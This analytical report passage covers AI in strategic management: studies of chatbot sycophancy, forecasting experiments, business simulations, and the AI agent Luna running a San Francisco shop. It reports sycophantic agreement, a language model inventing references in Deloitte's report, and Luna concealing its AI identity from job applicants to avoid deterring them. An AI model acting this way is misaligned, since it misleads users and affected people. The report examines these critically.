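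Chatbots probably become sycophantic during the stage of training that rewards the answers human raters prefer. Ozturk Birim and colleagues cite earlier research in which people tended to choose answers that confirmed what they already believed, so this training rewards agreement as well as accuracy.

A chatbot is likely to give the fashionable answer (trendslop) when a manager asks a neutral question, and to praise her plan (sycophancy) if she reveals it. A simple check is to ask about the plan in two separate conversations, once as a supporter and once as an opponent. If the chatbot agrees both times, its agreement is no evidence for either view. Romasanta and colleagues similarly recommend asking for the best possible case for the unfashionable option. The chatbot can then help find arguments, but a person still has to judge which is stronger.

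### Executives forecasting Nvidia's share price

In *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) tested whether people do judge the advice, using nearly 300 managers and executives. Each saw a chart of the recent share price of Nvidia, the maker of AI chips, and privately forecast the price one month ahead. The researchers then randomly assigned some to discuss the question with colleagues in small groups, without AI, and the others to consult ChatGPT without talking to colleagues. Everyone then made a second forecast.

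In *AI made executives worse at stock picking*, Çelebi (2025) reports that two groups of executives began with similar stock price forecasts. Those who then consulted ChatGPT raised their forecasts by $5.11 on average, while those who talked to colleagues lowered theirs by $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT group's revised forecasts proved less accurate than its original ones, and the discussion group's proved more accurate. The ChatGPT users also became more likely to forecast prices to the cent, which the researchers took as a sign of overconfidence.

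The result on optimism is more solid than the result on accuracy. Because participants were randomly assigned, the consultation probably caused the $7.31 difference between the groups. But they were all forecasting the same price on the same day, so their accuracy was tested against only one outcome. If Nvidia's shares had risen sharply that month, the optimistic forecasts would have looked accurate. The experiment also had no third group that reconsidered their forecasts alone, so some of the gap may reflect the benefits of discussion. The executives used a version of ChatGPT without live market data, a limitation that many later systems do not have.

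A later paper, *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025), suggests that this optimism is systematic. The researchers asked language models for short-term forecasts from past returns and price charts. Individual shares tend to reverse after a run in one direction, but the models expected the run to continue. Their forecasts were too optimistic on average and their ranges too narrow. The researchers note that people extrapolate in a similar way, but they found the tendency hard to remove from the models. An executive who consults a chatbot about a rising chart may therefore get a forecast with the same bias as her own.

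The researchers suggest that colleagues in a group moderate their views because nobody wants to look naive, and that people feel a kind of vertigo at a steep price chart, which a program does not. This is speculation, but a group of five does at least start with five separate forecasts, while a chatbot's user starts with one.

### Cognitive surrender

The Nvidia experiment could not show whether the executives had weighed ChatGPT's answer or merely adopted it. Shaw and Nave (2026) studied this question in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, using three experiments at the Wharton School with 1,372 participants. They build on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's well-known distinction between fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). They propose calling the use of AI "System 3", and they define "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's output with minimal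 scrutiny, so that it overrides both intuition and deliberation.

Their participants answered questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10. Anyone can check an answer in a few seconds with school arithmetic, so a participant who passes on a wrong one probably didn't check it.

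*"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*, an article by Kyle Orland for Ars Technica, reports that participants accepted faulty AI reasoning 73.2 per cent of the time and overruled it 19.7 per cent. The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* reports that people accepted wrong answers 80 per cent of the time.

This is automation bias, which researchers first described among pilots and other people who supervise machines. It can lead people to act on a wrong instruction from the machine, or to miss a problem because the machine did not point it out. The Wharton experiments measured the first kind of error. The second may matter more for strategy, since nothing prompts a manager who reads a chatbot's five options to think of a sixth.

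Wharton Executive Education (2026) somewhat overstates how far the findings apply when it presents them as important for anyone who manages people. A director deciding on a merger has a reputation to protect and colleagues who will argue, while a participant in an online puzzle has little at stake. Trusting a chatbot can also be sensible. Someone who has seen it solve nineteen puzzles correctly has good reason to accept its twentieth answer without checking, even though this will sometimes lead to a mistake. But a manager rarely has such a record for strategic advice, so her trust probably comes from how well the answer reads or how the chatbot did on easier work.

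Some research points the other way. Ozturk Birim and colleagues cite studies in which managers gave an algorithm's advice a weight of only 25 to 30 per cent. A manager who expected sales of 100 and received a forecast of 200 would predict 125 to 130. People seem to discount advice when they already hold a view and accept it without question when they do not. That would fit both sets of results, though nobody has tested it directly on strategic decisions.

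### Do people and AI decide better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The finding is evidence against an assumption many firms make, that a person and an AI together will do better than either alone. The difference was 0.23 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), which would be a loss of about 2 points on a task where scores averaged 70 with a standard deviation of 10.

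The comparison is between the pair and whichever of the two does better alone. If a manager gets 70 per cent of cases right, an AI gets 90 and the pair gets 85, the pair does much better than the manager alone but worse than the AI alone. The result is therefore consistent with later, more positive ones. Ozturk Birim and colleagues cite studies from 2025 and 2026 in which teams of people and AI beat people alone on well-defined tasks, with productivity gains of up to 50 per cent in some field experiments.

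Vaccaro and colleagues also found that combining people and AI beat either alone when the people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. An invented example shows why. Suppose an AI is right in 90 cases out of 100 and a reviewer, working alone, is right in 80. The reviewer overrules the AI in 20 cases. If she picks them at random, the pair gets 72 of the 80 cases she left alone and 16 of the 20 she changed, for a total of 88, which is worse than the AI's 90. If she is good at spotting the AI's errors, and 8 of the 10 are among her 20 cases, the pair gets 78 plus 16, or 94.

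Human review therefore adds value only when the reviewer can tell which of the AI's answers are wrong. Being nearly as good as the AI on average is not enough. The experiments in the meta-analysis date from before mid-2024, when the AI was usually weaker than it is now. As models improve, there are more tasks on which human involvement makes the result worse. In some recent experiments, discussed with the simulated chief executives, models predicted business outcomes better than managers did. This is the best argument against human sign-off as a way to improve decisions, but it does not affect the other reason for sign-off, which is that someone should answer for the result.

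A 2023 experiment at Boston Consulting Group was an early example of how hard it is to tell which tasks AI can handle. Consultants who used GPT-4 did better on a range of ordinary assignments, but were less likely to reach the right answer on a business case that the researchers had chosen to be just beyond the model's abilities. The consultants had no signal that this case was beyond the model. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard warns against overtrusting polished output in its summary of the work.

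### Deloitte's invented references

In 2025, Deloitte, one of the world's four largest accounting and consulting firms, failed to catch fabricated material in a report for Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. The department had paid it about A$440,000 to examine the computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The report, which the department published that summer, contained references to academic works that do not exist and a made-up quotation from a court judgment.

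Neither the firm nor the department noticed the errors. Christopher Rudge, a legal scholar at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited one of his colleagues with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. He guessed at once that an AI had invented it, then found more errors and told the press. In October the department published a corrected version, in which Deloitte disclosed that it had used a language model, GPT-4o, for part of the work. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed.

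The recommendations may have rested on interviews and system tests, which the false references did not affect. But if a report can lose much of its supporting literature without any change to its conclusions, the literature was probably decorative, and no one at the department had been relying on it. The episode involved a report that advised officials, not a decision by AI. Invented sources are also easier to catch than a flawed strategic argument, because looking up a title takes a minute.

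### What human sign-off needs

A reviewer needs time to check AI-written work. According to Ars Technica, the Wharton researchers also looked at how time pressure and incentives affect people's willingness to hand their thinking to AI, and haste is unlikely to make anyone more careful. In Deloitte's case, checking a list of 140 references at one minute per title would take more than two hours, and would establish only that the works exist. Someone would still have to read them to find out whether they support the argument. A manager who receives ten AI-written proposals in a day and has to approve them by evening cannot check them this way, even if company policy requires it.

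Extra time doesn't help a reviewer much if she knows only what the AI has told her. Rudge caught the false book because he knew his colleague's work, and the executives who improved their Nvidia forecasts did so by hearing from people who had thought about the question separately. The simplest way to protect such independent knowledge is to have the reviewer write down her own answer, with reasons, before she sees the AI's. This doesn't protect it completely, because the Nvidia participants had done the same and ChatGPT still swayed them. But it does give the board a record to check. If a director wrote that the company should wait, then approved an acquisition an hour after reading the AI's recommendation, the board can ask what she learned that changed her mind.

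The reviewer must also be able to reject the AI's recommendation, which depends partly on her formal authority and partly on the consequences she faces afterwards. Zillow's employees saw that the company was overpaying and said so, but they could not stop the purchases. Even a reviewer with that authority may hesitate, because if she overrules the AI and is wrong, the mistake is clearly hers, whereas if she approves a bad recommendation, she can blame the system. Approving is therefore safer for her unless the firm holds her equally responsible for both mistakes. But a firm can also use a reviewer who has no power to refuse as someone to blame, a problem discussed later under legal responsibility.

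Firms can test whether their reviewers meet these conditions by slipping in some recommendations with known errors and counting how many the reviewers stop, much as airports add images of weapons to the X-ray screens that their staff watch. This is more informative than counting how often reviewers reject recommendations, since they may reject few simply because the AI is good. The test works for frequent decisions, but mergers and new factories are too rare for it, so for those the firm has to rely on the written prior view and on directors who are willing to argue.

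All of this takes up much of the time AI was supposed to save. That may be reason enough to drop the review and accept some mistakes when a company is handling ten thousand customer queries. But a few weeks of directors' time is a small part of the cost of a decision the company makes once a decade.

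## Language models as simulated chief executives and as forecasters of new ventures

Whether directors should spend weeks checking a model's advice depends partly on how well the model does the work alone. Researchers have tested this by giving people and models the same strategic problem and scoring both. Some tests ask for forecasts that can be checked against later events, and others put the model in charge of an invented company. These tests are the strongest evidence so far that language models can do strategic work.

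The early studies compared models with expert opinion. *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim, 2024) used material from a start-up accelerator and a start-up competition, and found that language models wrote and assessed strategies about as well as entrepreneurs and investors. But a model that agrees with investors may make the same mistakes they do.

### A forecasting contest on live ventures

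Another problem with checking forecasts against real results is that the model may have read those results during training. If a model is asked in 2026 which of two companies grew faster in 2015, its answer won't show whether it forecast the result or recalled it. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) avoided this in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, a draft paper from February, by asking about results that did not exist yet.

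The researchers took 30 technology projects from Kickstarter, a website where inventors raise money from the public, usually by selling a product before it is made. The projects were all based in the United States, had funding goals of at least $10,000 and launched after the training data of every model in the study ended. They included a robot carpet cleaner, a compact milling machine and an app for finding basketball games. The researchers collected every forecast between 31 October and 2 November 2025, while the projects were still raising money, and put the forecasts in a public archive before anyone knew the results.

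Models and people read the same summaries of about 500 words, which GPT-5 wrote from the project pages. The summaries covered the product, the team and the risks, but left out names and the money raised so far. Nineteen models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, compared every pair of projects and picked the one they expected to raise more. Each model compared each pair twice, with the order reversed to cancel out any preference for the project listed first, for a total of 870 comparisons. The number of comparisons a project won determined its rank.

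The researchers recruited 346 managers online as human judges, gave each of them three pairs of projects to compare, and combined the answers into one ranking. They also asked three current or recent MBA students with experience in fields such as venture capital and investment banking to rank all 30 projects. These three, whom the researchers call investors, worked on paper and on camera so that they couldn't use AI.

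The main score was Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the forecast order matches the real one, −1 if it is exactly reversed, and around 0 for guesswork. To calculate it, take the difference between each item's forecast rank and its actual rank, square the differences and add them up. If the sum is D and there are n items, the correlation is 1 − 6D / (n(n² − 1)). Here are two forecasts for four invented ventures:

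| Venture | Actual rank | Forecast 1 | Squared difference | Forecast 2 | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Sum | | | 2 | | 12 |

With four items, n(n² − 1) is 60, so Forecast 1 scores 1 − 12/60 = 0.8 and Forecast 2 scores 1 − 72/60 = −0.2. Forecast 2 has B, C and D in the right order, and its only real mistake is putting the best venture last, but squaring the rank differences makes large errors count disproportionately.

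The researchers also counted how many pairs of projects each judge had put in the right order. As a third measure, they calculated the money raised by each judge's five favourite projects as a percentage of the money raised by the five most successful. Random picks would have averaged 19 per cent.

| Judge | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Share of top-five money |
|---|---|---|---|
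| Gemini 2.5 Pro (best model) | 0.74 | 79% | over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | about 50% |
| 346 managers, combined | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | under 50% |

The models averaged about 0.51, slightly better than the best investor. The gap between Gemini and the managers is too large to attribute to chance. Gemini's lead over the best investor is less certain (p = 0.063, just outside the usual 5 per cent threshold), and picking the best of 19 models after seeing the results overstates its ability. In a second sample of 26 projects, Gemini and the GPT-5 models were again among the strongest, though they scored lower than in the first sample. No people took part in the second test.

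A firm would have had trouble predicting which model would do best. The Claude models, which score well on most standard tests, ranked near the bottom, and the smallest Gemma model beat the largest. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, accounted for about a third of the differences between models.

The money column depends almost entirely on two projects. A control ring for heavy keyboard users raised $481,926 and a modular vacuum cleaner raised $428,684. Together they raised more than two-thirds of the total for all 30 projects. The managers' combined ranking had both in its top five, while the best investor's ranking did not have both. For someone investing money, identifying those two matters more than the order of the other 28, but two projects are too few to show that the managers were good at spotting winners.

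Adding human judgement to the best model made its forecasts less accurate. When Csaszar and colleagues combined Gemini's ranking with the best investor's, the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.67. This agrees with what Vaccaro and colleagues found for tasks on which the AI is the better judge. In an experiment summarised by the Academy of Management, AI help led managers under time pressure to consider more factors and feel more overloaded, but it did not improve their foresight.

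### Simple rules and expert judgment

Simple statistical formulas matched or beat experts' predictions long before language models existed. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a review of some twenty studies that compared the two on questions such as how students would do in training and whether released prisoners would reoffend. The formulas did at least as well as the experts in nearly every study, and later research has mostly supported that result.

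One reason is that a formula always gives the same answer to the same facts, while a person's answer varies with mood, tiredness and the previous case. Csaszar and colleagues think language models share some of this advantage, since they give fairly stable answers when the instructions stay the same.

A crude rule does well at predicting which Kickstarter project in a pair raised more money. The rule always picks a physical product over anything Kickstarter lists under apps, software or web, and tosses a coin when both projects are of the same kind. Applied to the paper's list of projects and the sums they raised, it puts about 69 per cent of the pairs in the right order, which is slightly better than the best investor and far better than the managers.

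The comparison is unfair to the people, because it is easy to find a good rule once the results are known, but it suggests that some of the models' lead came from knowledge of what sells on crowdfunding sites, not from insight into each venture. The models were also told to act as crowdfunding analysts, while the managers' instructions mentioned only "potential customers and donors", although a heading in the summaries referred to crowdfunding. Gemini did better than the rule, so its predictions must have reflected more than the difference between gadgets and apps.

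Statistical rules need repeated cases and a measurable outcome, because someone has to find out which facts predicted the result in past cases and then check the rule on new ones. That is possible for Kickstarter, where thousands of projects have ended with a published funding total, but not for most strategic decisions.

Formulas also miss unusual facts. Meehl's example was a man whose habits suggest that he will go to the cinema tonight, but who has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should overrule the formula. Experts tend to find such exceptions too often, which is one reason they predict less accurately than formulas over many cases. But a merger may depend on a fact that has never come up before, such as a chief engineer who will leave if it goes ahead. Unlike a fixed formula, a language model could take that fact into account if someone included it in the prompt.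 Nobody knows how well models weigh such facts, because the Kickstarter contest gave everyone the same standard summary.

### Running an invented company

Unlike a forecaster, a chief executive has to live with the consequences of her decisions, because this year's investment limits what the firm can do next year. Business simulations test how well players handle this by making them take a series of decisions with lasting effects.

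The best-known comparison took place at Cambridge Judge Business School between February and July 2024. According to heise online's *AI as boss*, the participants were GPT-4o and 344 people, made up of students at Asian universities and managers from a South Asian bank. Each player ran a car company in a simplified mathematical model of the US car industry. According to Entrepreneur, the aim was to maximise the company's market value while avoiding being fired by a virtual board for as long as possible.

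GPT-4o did better than the top human players on nearly every measure. Mwanaspoti's *Can generative AI replace your CEO?* quotes the researchers as writing that it passed the best student's market share and profitability three rounds ahead. But it coped badly with unpredictable shocks, and TechSpot reported that the board was likely to dismiss it sooner. Zillow followed a similar pattern of success in normal conditions and failure after a shock. However, the researchers' result comes from one 2024 model in one game, which their own start-up had built.

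Other evidence suggests that models can adapt to change, at least in simpler settings. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five models from 2024 and 2025 with 360 people on three psychological tests. In one, players sorted cards by a hidden rule that could change, and most of the models did better than the people. In another, players bet on where a coin was hidden. People staked more as the odds improved, while o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 staked about 90 per cent whatever the odds and still got the highest scores. But a company that bets 90 per cent of its capital on a product may not be able to try again if it fails, whereas a card player who misses a rule change loses only a few points.

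Allen and McDonald (2026) ran a much broader test in *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, using 34 models and the past results of 249 MBA students. The test used Back Bay Battery, a business-school simulation for teaching innovation. The player runs a battery company that gets about 80 per cent of its revenue from an established technology and 20 per cent from a new one. Over eight periods, the player divides the research budget between the two, with incomplete information about customers and rivals. The researchers disguised the names so that models couldn't draw on training data about the game.

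Scores rose from GPT-3.5 to the models of early 2025, then fell. OpenAI's o3-mini did best, followed by o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and all four beat the students' average. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, all from the second half of 2025, did worse than both those earlier models and the average student. They made high profits from the old technology but invested too little in the new one.

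In the "trendslop" study, language models nearly always recommended the long term over the short term, and ChatGPT leaned towards exploring new business. GPT-5 did roughly the opposite when it ran a simulated company. The two studies tested different things, but the contrast is a reason to doubt that a model's advice shows how it would manage. Forecasting skill isn't a reliable guide either, since Gemini 2.5 Pro won the Kickstarter contest but scored below the students in the Back Bay Battery simulation.

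Whether the newer models played worse depends on how the game is scored. The score gives equal weight to total profit, total revenue and final revenue from the new technology, each rescaled to a common range, according to the project's website, *BBB Benchmark*. In an invented example, one player scores 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2 on the three parts, and another scores 0.7, 0.8 and 0.7. With equal weights, the second player wins by 0.73 to 0.60. If profit counts for three-quarters and the other two for an eighth each, the first wins by 0.85 to 0.71. The researchers chose equal weights, which is reasonable for a course on innovation, but an owner who plans to sell the company soon might prefer the first player.

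### Advisers who disagree

Chief executives also have to deal with colleagues who want different things and know different things. In June 2026, Dai, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be CEOs?*, published a test of this. The model plays the head of an invented company and must move money between its divisions, after hearing from four senior executives with information of their own:

| Adviser | Main concern | What the adviser knows in one scenario |
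|---|---|---|
| Finance chief | Cash and debt | A large shift could make lenders review their terms |
| Technology chief | Technical capacity | The growing division can absorb only 6 more points of the budget until it has better infrastructure |
| Operations chief | Keeping the business running | Another division's service capacity is fragile |
| Marketing chief | Timing and demand | The chance to win customers is closing, so 20 to 25 per cent should move now |

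The model has to name the divisions to take money from and those to give it to, decide how much to move and explain how it weighed the advice. It must also obey fixed limits, such as a minimum budget for each division. The 13 scenarios cover seven companies, and some follow a company over several rounds. A program with fixed rules scores each plan on whether it reconciles the advice, moves an amount that suits the company's condition, takes earlier decisions into account and is valid.

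| Model | Reconciling advice | Boldness | History | Validity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-27B | 78 | 70 | 72 | 93 | 73.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 81 | 68 | 74 | 91 | 71.9 |
| Qwen-Plus | 74 | 61 | 67 | 86 | 67.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 69 | 63 | 65 | 82 | 65.8 |
| Nemotron-9B | 66 | 58 | 62 | 79 | 63.9 |

The most common error was not being bold enough, which the program marked in 21 of the 65 plans (five models in 13 scenarios). It marked 13 as sending money to the wrong divisions and 10 as inconsistent with earlier decisions. Only five broke a fixed limit. In the scenario above, Claude 3.5 Haiku's mistake was to move 21 per cent largely because the marketing chief wanted it. In another, a shock cut the market for a growing division by 35 per cent, but the same model moved only 3 per cent, on the grounds that the division still had long-term potential.

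Most of the models that Dai and colleagues call "frontier" are small, and Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. Each model had one attempt per scenario, and no people took the test. A single model produced the advisers' views and the final decision in one pass, so it never had to get information from a colleague who was withholding it. The researchers conclude that models which engage more with conflicting advice act less decisively. Their averages don't clearly support this. The two models that reconciled advice best also scored highest on boldness, though that score measures whether a shift was the right size, not how large it was.

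A bigger problem is that no outcome shows which plan was best, whereas the Kickstarter forecasts could be checked against what the public spent. The researchers specified in advance what kinds of plan were acceptable, based partly on research linking bold reallocation to company performance. In the scenario with the four advisers, Gemma's plan scored 82 for moving 14 per cent, apparently all to the growing division, although the technology chief had said that division could absorb only 6 points. Nemotron moved 6 per cent and scored 61. The researchers may be right that 6 per cent was too cautious, but the score measures agreement with them.

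### What a strategy does for the people who follow it

A strategy also tells people in different parts of a company what to expect from one another. Suppose a retailer's head of stores is choosing between small city shops and large suburban ones, while the head of purchasing chooses what to sell. Choosing the better format is worth $10 million, and matching the format to the products is worth $15 million (the figures are invented). The head of stores is 70 per cent sure that city shops are better, so following her own judgement is worth $7 million on average. She would gain more by matching the products, but neither she nor her colleague knows what the other will choose. If the company announces that it will open city shops, both can plan for them, and the announcement can be valuable even if suburban shops would have been slightly better.

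Gans (2025), in *AI as Strategist*, uses this idea to work out when an AI could do the job. He builds on the economist Eric Van den Steen's definition of strategy as "the smallest set of choices to optimally guide other choices". In Gans's model, a company earns money from each correct decision and from each pair of decisions that fit together. A strategist can either make a decision (control) or announce a recommendation that the responsible manager may ignore (influence). These correspond to the AI deciding and advising, in the terms used earlier.

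The gain from letting an AI decide, rather than advise, depends on how often managers follow its advice. If the AI is right with probability s, the manager is right with probability m, and she follows the AI with probability r, then the chance of a correct decision is rs + (1 − r)m. In one of Gans's examples, about risk rules at a financial firm, s is 0.9, m is 0.7 and r is 0.6, so the manager is right 82 per cent of the time with the AI's advice. Letting the AI decide would raise that to 90 per cent, a gain of 8 points. If the manager followed the advice 95 per cent of the time, she would be right 89 per cent of the time, and the gain would be only 1 point.

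Gans concludes that giving an AI formal authority adds most when it has a moderate amount of data, because its advice is then often right but doesn't convince people. When there is plenty of data, the evidence persuades people, so the AI has little need for authority. When there is very little, giving it control isn't worth much because its advice isn't either. The case for letting an AI decide is therefore hard to act on, because the people who would have to hand over authority are the ones who remain unconvinced.

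These results assume that AI is strong where data is rich and that people are better at intuition and judgement, which Gans himself calls a caricature. The Kickstarter contest gives some reason to doubt that people have this advantage, because the models were better at guessing from a short description which gadget the public would want, a task that seems to require intuition.

A strategy also has to be reliable, since nobody will plan around one that may change next month. Van den Steen's theory implies that a chief executive's strategy works better than an outsider's because she controls the decisions that carry it out. Gans compares an AI to a consultant, who may analyse well but lacks that control. He also suggests that an AI could commit more credibly than a person because it follows rules. Today's language models don't fit that description well, since they can answer the same question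 differently on different days. A board could solve this by adopting one answer and sticking to it, but people would then be relying on the board's commitment rather than the AI's.

Gans also points out that an AI could explain a strategy to every manager at once, while a chief executive has limited time. This could be an advantage in a large company, provided the explanations agree. A sycophantic chatbot might tell the head of stores that the strategy favours city shops and the head of purchasing that it leaves room for garden furniture, so that both are pleased but make plans that conflict.

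### The parts of the job that nobody has tested

In all these tests, the researchers chose the goal. They told the forecasters to predict money raised and the Cambridge players to maximise market value, and they decided how much Back Bay Battery's new technology should count. A real board has to choose its own goal first. A carmaker that gives up petrol engines trades jobs now against sales later, and even with better forecasts of both, it would still have to decide how many jobs a given gain in sales is worth. AI can help by spelling out how each option would affect each group, but choosing between the options means deciding whose interests come first.

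The tests mostly supplied the options too. The Kickstarter models ranked ventures that other people had invented. Some strategy scholars argue that good strategy starts with a new theory of what customers might want, for which no data exists yet. Csaszar and colleagues discuss this objection and accept that their contest cannot settle the question, because it measured only the evaluation of existing ideas. The models' forecasts also had no effect on the results, whereas rivals react to a company's strategic decisions.

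These tests almost entirely leave out the need to win consent. The operations chief in the test by Dai and colleagues can object to a plan but cannot resign over it, and the invented divisions have no staff who might strike. The Cambridge game came closest because its board could dismiss the player, though dismissal only ended the game. GPT-4o did worse than people at avoiding dismissal. Language models may turn out to be good at persuading staff to accept a plan, but that would not give them the right to impose it, which shareholders and the law give to particular people.

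Many human chief executives choose poor goals and lose the confidence of their staff, and no study has compared them with a model at choosing goals or keeping that confidence. The Kickstarter result gives a company that screens hundreds of similar proposals a year good reason to try letting a model rank them, checking its forecasts against what happens and using people's time to find better proposals. It is a much weaker reason to let a model choose a merger, because the company can't check its forecasts on a hundred similar deals and the staff of both firms have to make the merger work.

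## A shop in San Francisco managed by an AI agent

An AI agent called Luna, built on Anthropic's Claude models, manages Andon Market, a shop that opened on 1 April 2026 in San Francisco's Cow Hollow neighbourhood. The shop sells books, candles, prints, games and branded merchandise. Unlike company simulations, it has a landlord and employees who oversleep. Andon Labs, which owns the shop, is a start-up that tests how AI agents cope with real businesses. Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund founded it in 2023.

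According to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. It gave Luna $100,000, a corporate credit card, internet access and instructions to open a store and make a profit. Luna also has email, a phone line and access to the shop's security cameras, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. Workers message it on Slack, an office chat program, and customers order by picking up a blue telephone.

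The name Luna refers to a job more than to a particular model. Petersson told KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* that the company would switch to better models as they came out. The Next Web names Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model behind Luna, while Andon Labs says Luna was running on Claude Opus 4.8 when it recommended dismissing a worker. During another incident, in July, it was running on Claude Fable 5.

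### What people still did

In Andon Market's blog post *On Running a Real Business*, Luna claims to make dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input. When a tool breaks or the strategy is unclear, Luna asks "the Board", apparently its name for the people at Andon Labs. Their monitoring program compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts them when Luna breaks a rule. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report, adds that the company obtained the permits and that its staff sort out a worker's pay if Luna cancels a shift.

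| Matter | Luna | People at Andon Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Premises | Designed the shop and hired painters | Signed the lease and obtained the permits |
| Stock, prices and opening hours | Decided and acted | Could step in |
| Hiring | Advertised, interviewed and made offers | Became the legal employer |
| Dismissal | Recommended it | Prompted, reviewed and carried it out |

People therefore made the largest commitment, $270,000 in rent over three years, which is almost three times Luna's whole budget. Andon Labs had also settled on a shop before Luna had any say. Luna chose the kind of shop, which is the closest it came to a strategic decision. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes a boutique like any other, with mediocre home decor. This may be another case of the generic advice that Romasanta and colleagues found, though many people open similar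 boutiques.

### Stock, hiring and schedules

Luna's mistakes with stock were cheap and easy to see. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the remaining 999 on sale. It also bought too many kinds of scented candle. To paint the storefront, it picked a painter in Afghanistan, probably because the location menu lists countries alphabetically.

Luna advertised the shop's jobs on Indeed, a recruitment website, and held about 20 interviews by video call with its camera off. The calls lasted 5 to 15 minutes, and some applicants got an offer after just one. Luna turned down students of computer science and physics because they had no retail experience, a defensible choice for a shop. It did not always tell applicants that it was an AI. When one remarked on the missing picture, Luna replied, "I'm an AI. I have no face!" It had not mentioned this in the advertisement because,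 it explained, saying so would "likely deter good applicants". That reasoning is sound if the only goal is to fill the post, but it leaves out the applicants' interest in knowing who would be managing them.

SUCCESS, a business magazine, reports that Luna set women's pay $2 an hour below that of a man it hired. With so few employees, the gap is weak evidence of bias. Axios mentions a male store lead, and if he is the better-paid worker, seniority could explain the gap. An ordinary employer would still have to be able to explain it, but an agent that sets pay one hire at a time may never compare its employees' wages.

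The day after the opening, Luna lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask whether someone could come in. Luna also scheduled too few people for the weekend rush, and changed the plan after the staff spoke to it about this.

John Torous and Jill Noorily, from a Boston hospital's digital psychiatry division, visited the shop in June and tried to buy a pair of mugs. Luna was offline, and the employee on duty was not authorised to take payment. The purchase then took about two weeks of email, during which payment links failed and Luna never answered some of the messages. The mugs arrived broken. A human manager who was out that day would probably have made sure that someone else could take payment.

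### The dismissal

The shop had no rules for its workers until Andon Labs asked Luna whether there were any. Luna immediately wrote a full handbook. Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?* reports that under the attendance policy, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days could lead to a formal written warning, and further lateness could lead to fewer hours or dismissal.

Luna then lost track of the handbook. A language model has no record of its earlier work except the text it receives each time it runs. An agent that works for months produces more text than the model can take in, so the software around it typically gives the model the recent part and stores the rest, which the agent has to look up. Luna found the handbook when Andon Labs asked, so it was still in storage. But Luna did not look for a policy on lateness when a worker sent a message about running late.

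One employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. On one Sunday, the employee was working alone and opened the shop 68 minutes late. TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising an article in The Decoder, reports that Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals. One morning the employee promised to arrive by 10:45. Luna replied that this was "no problem at all" and that the first hour was always quiet. The employee clocked in at 11:08.

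After Andon Labs had Luna search for the handbook, Luna proposed a documented verbal warning, on the grounds that no formal step was on file. The Next Web says Luna had been issuing warnings for months, which is hard to reconcile with that reason. An Andon Labs staff member then told Luna that several conversations about the lateness had already happened offline, and asked it to "think about if this is really the right fit". Luna recommended parting ways with the employee only after this message. Petersson admitted to Time magazine that the message was "a leading question", according to The Indian Express' *In a first, AI boss fires human employee in US* (2026).

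The headline of Perrigo's (2026) Time article, *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*, attributes the decision to the AI. In this report's terms, Luna advised, and people decided and acted. Even the advice was partly theirs, because a person formed a view, put it to Luna, received it back as Luna's recommendation and then approved it. Zillow's managers had likewise used their model to defend prices they had raised themselves. A manager who wants to fire someone could use an agent this way to make the choice look impartial.

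Petersson defended the dismissal as warranted under a clearly stated policy. But the policy counted *unexcused* late arrivals, and Luna had excused at least some of the employee's in writing, so the handbook supports the dismissal less clearly than he suggests. The dismissal may well have been fair anyway, because the employee had other problems on record, including buying personal snacks on the company card and leaving the shop unattended.

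In a post of 14 August, quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), Andon Labs called the dismissal "a single event and admittedly one where we had to remind her to act". The company also replayed the case on seven leading models and reported that "most models would have done the same", which makes it unlikely that the recommendation was a quirk of Opus 4.8. But if the replay included the leading question, the result may mainly show that most models follow the suggestion in it. A more informative test would run the case twice, once with a supervisor who wants to dismiss the worker and once with one who wants to keep them, and count how many models change their answer.

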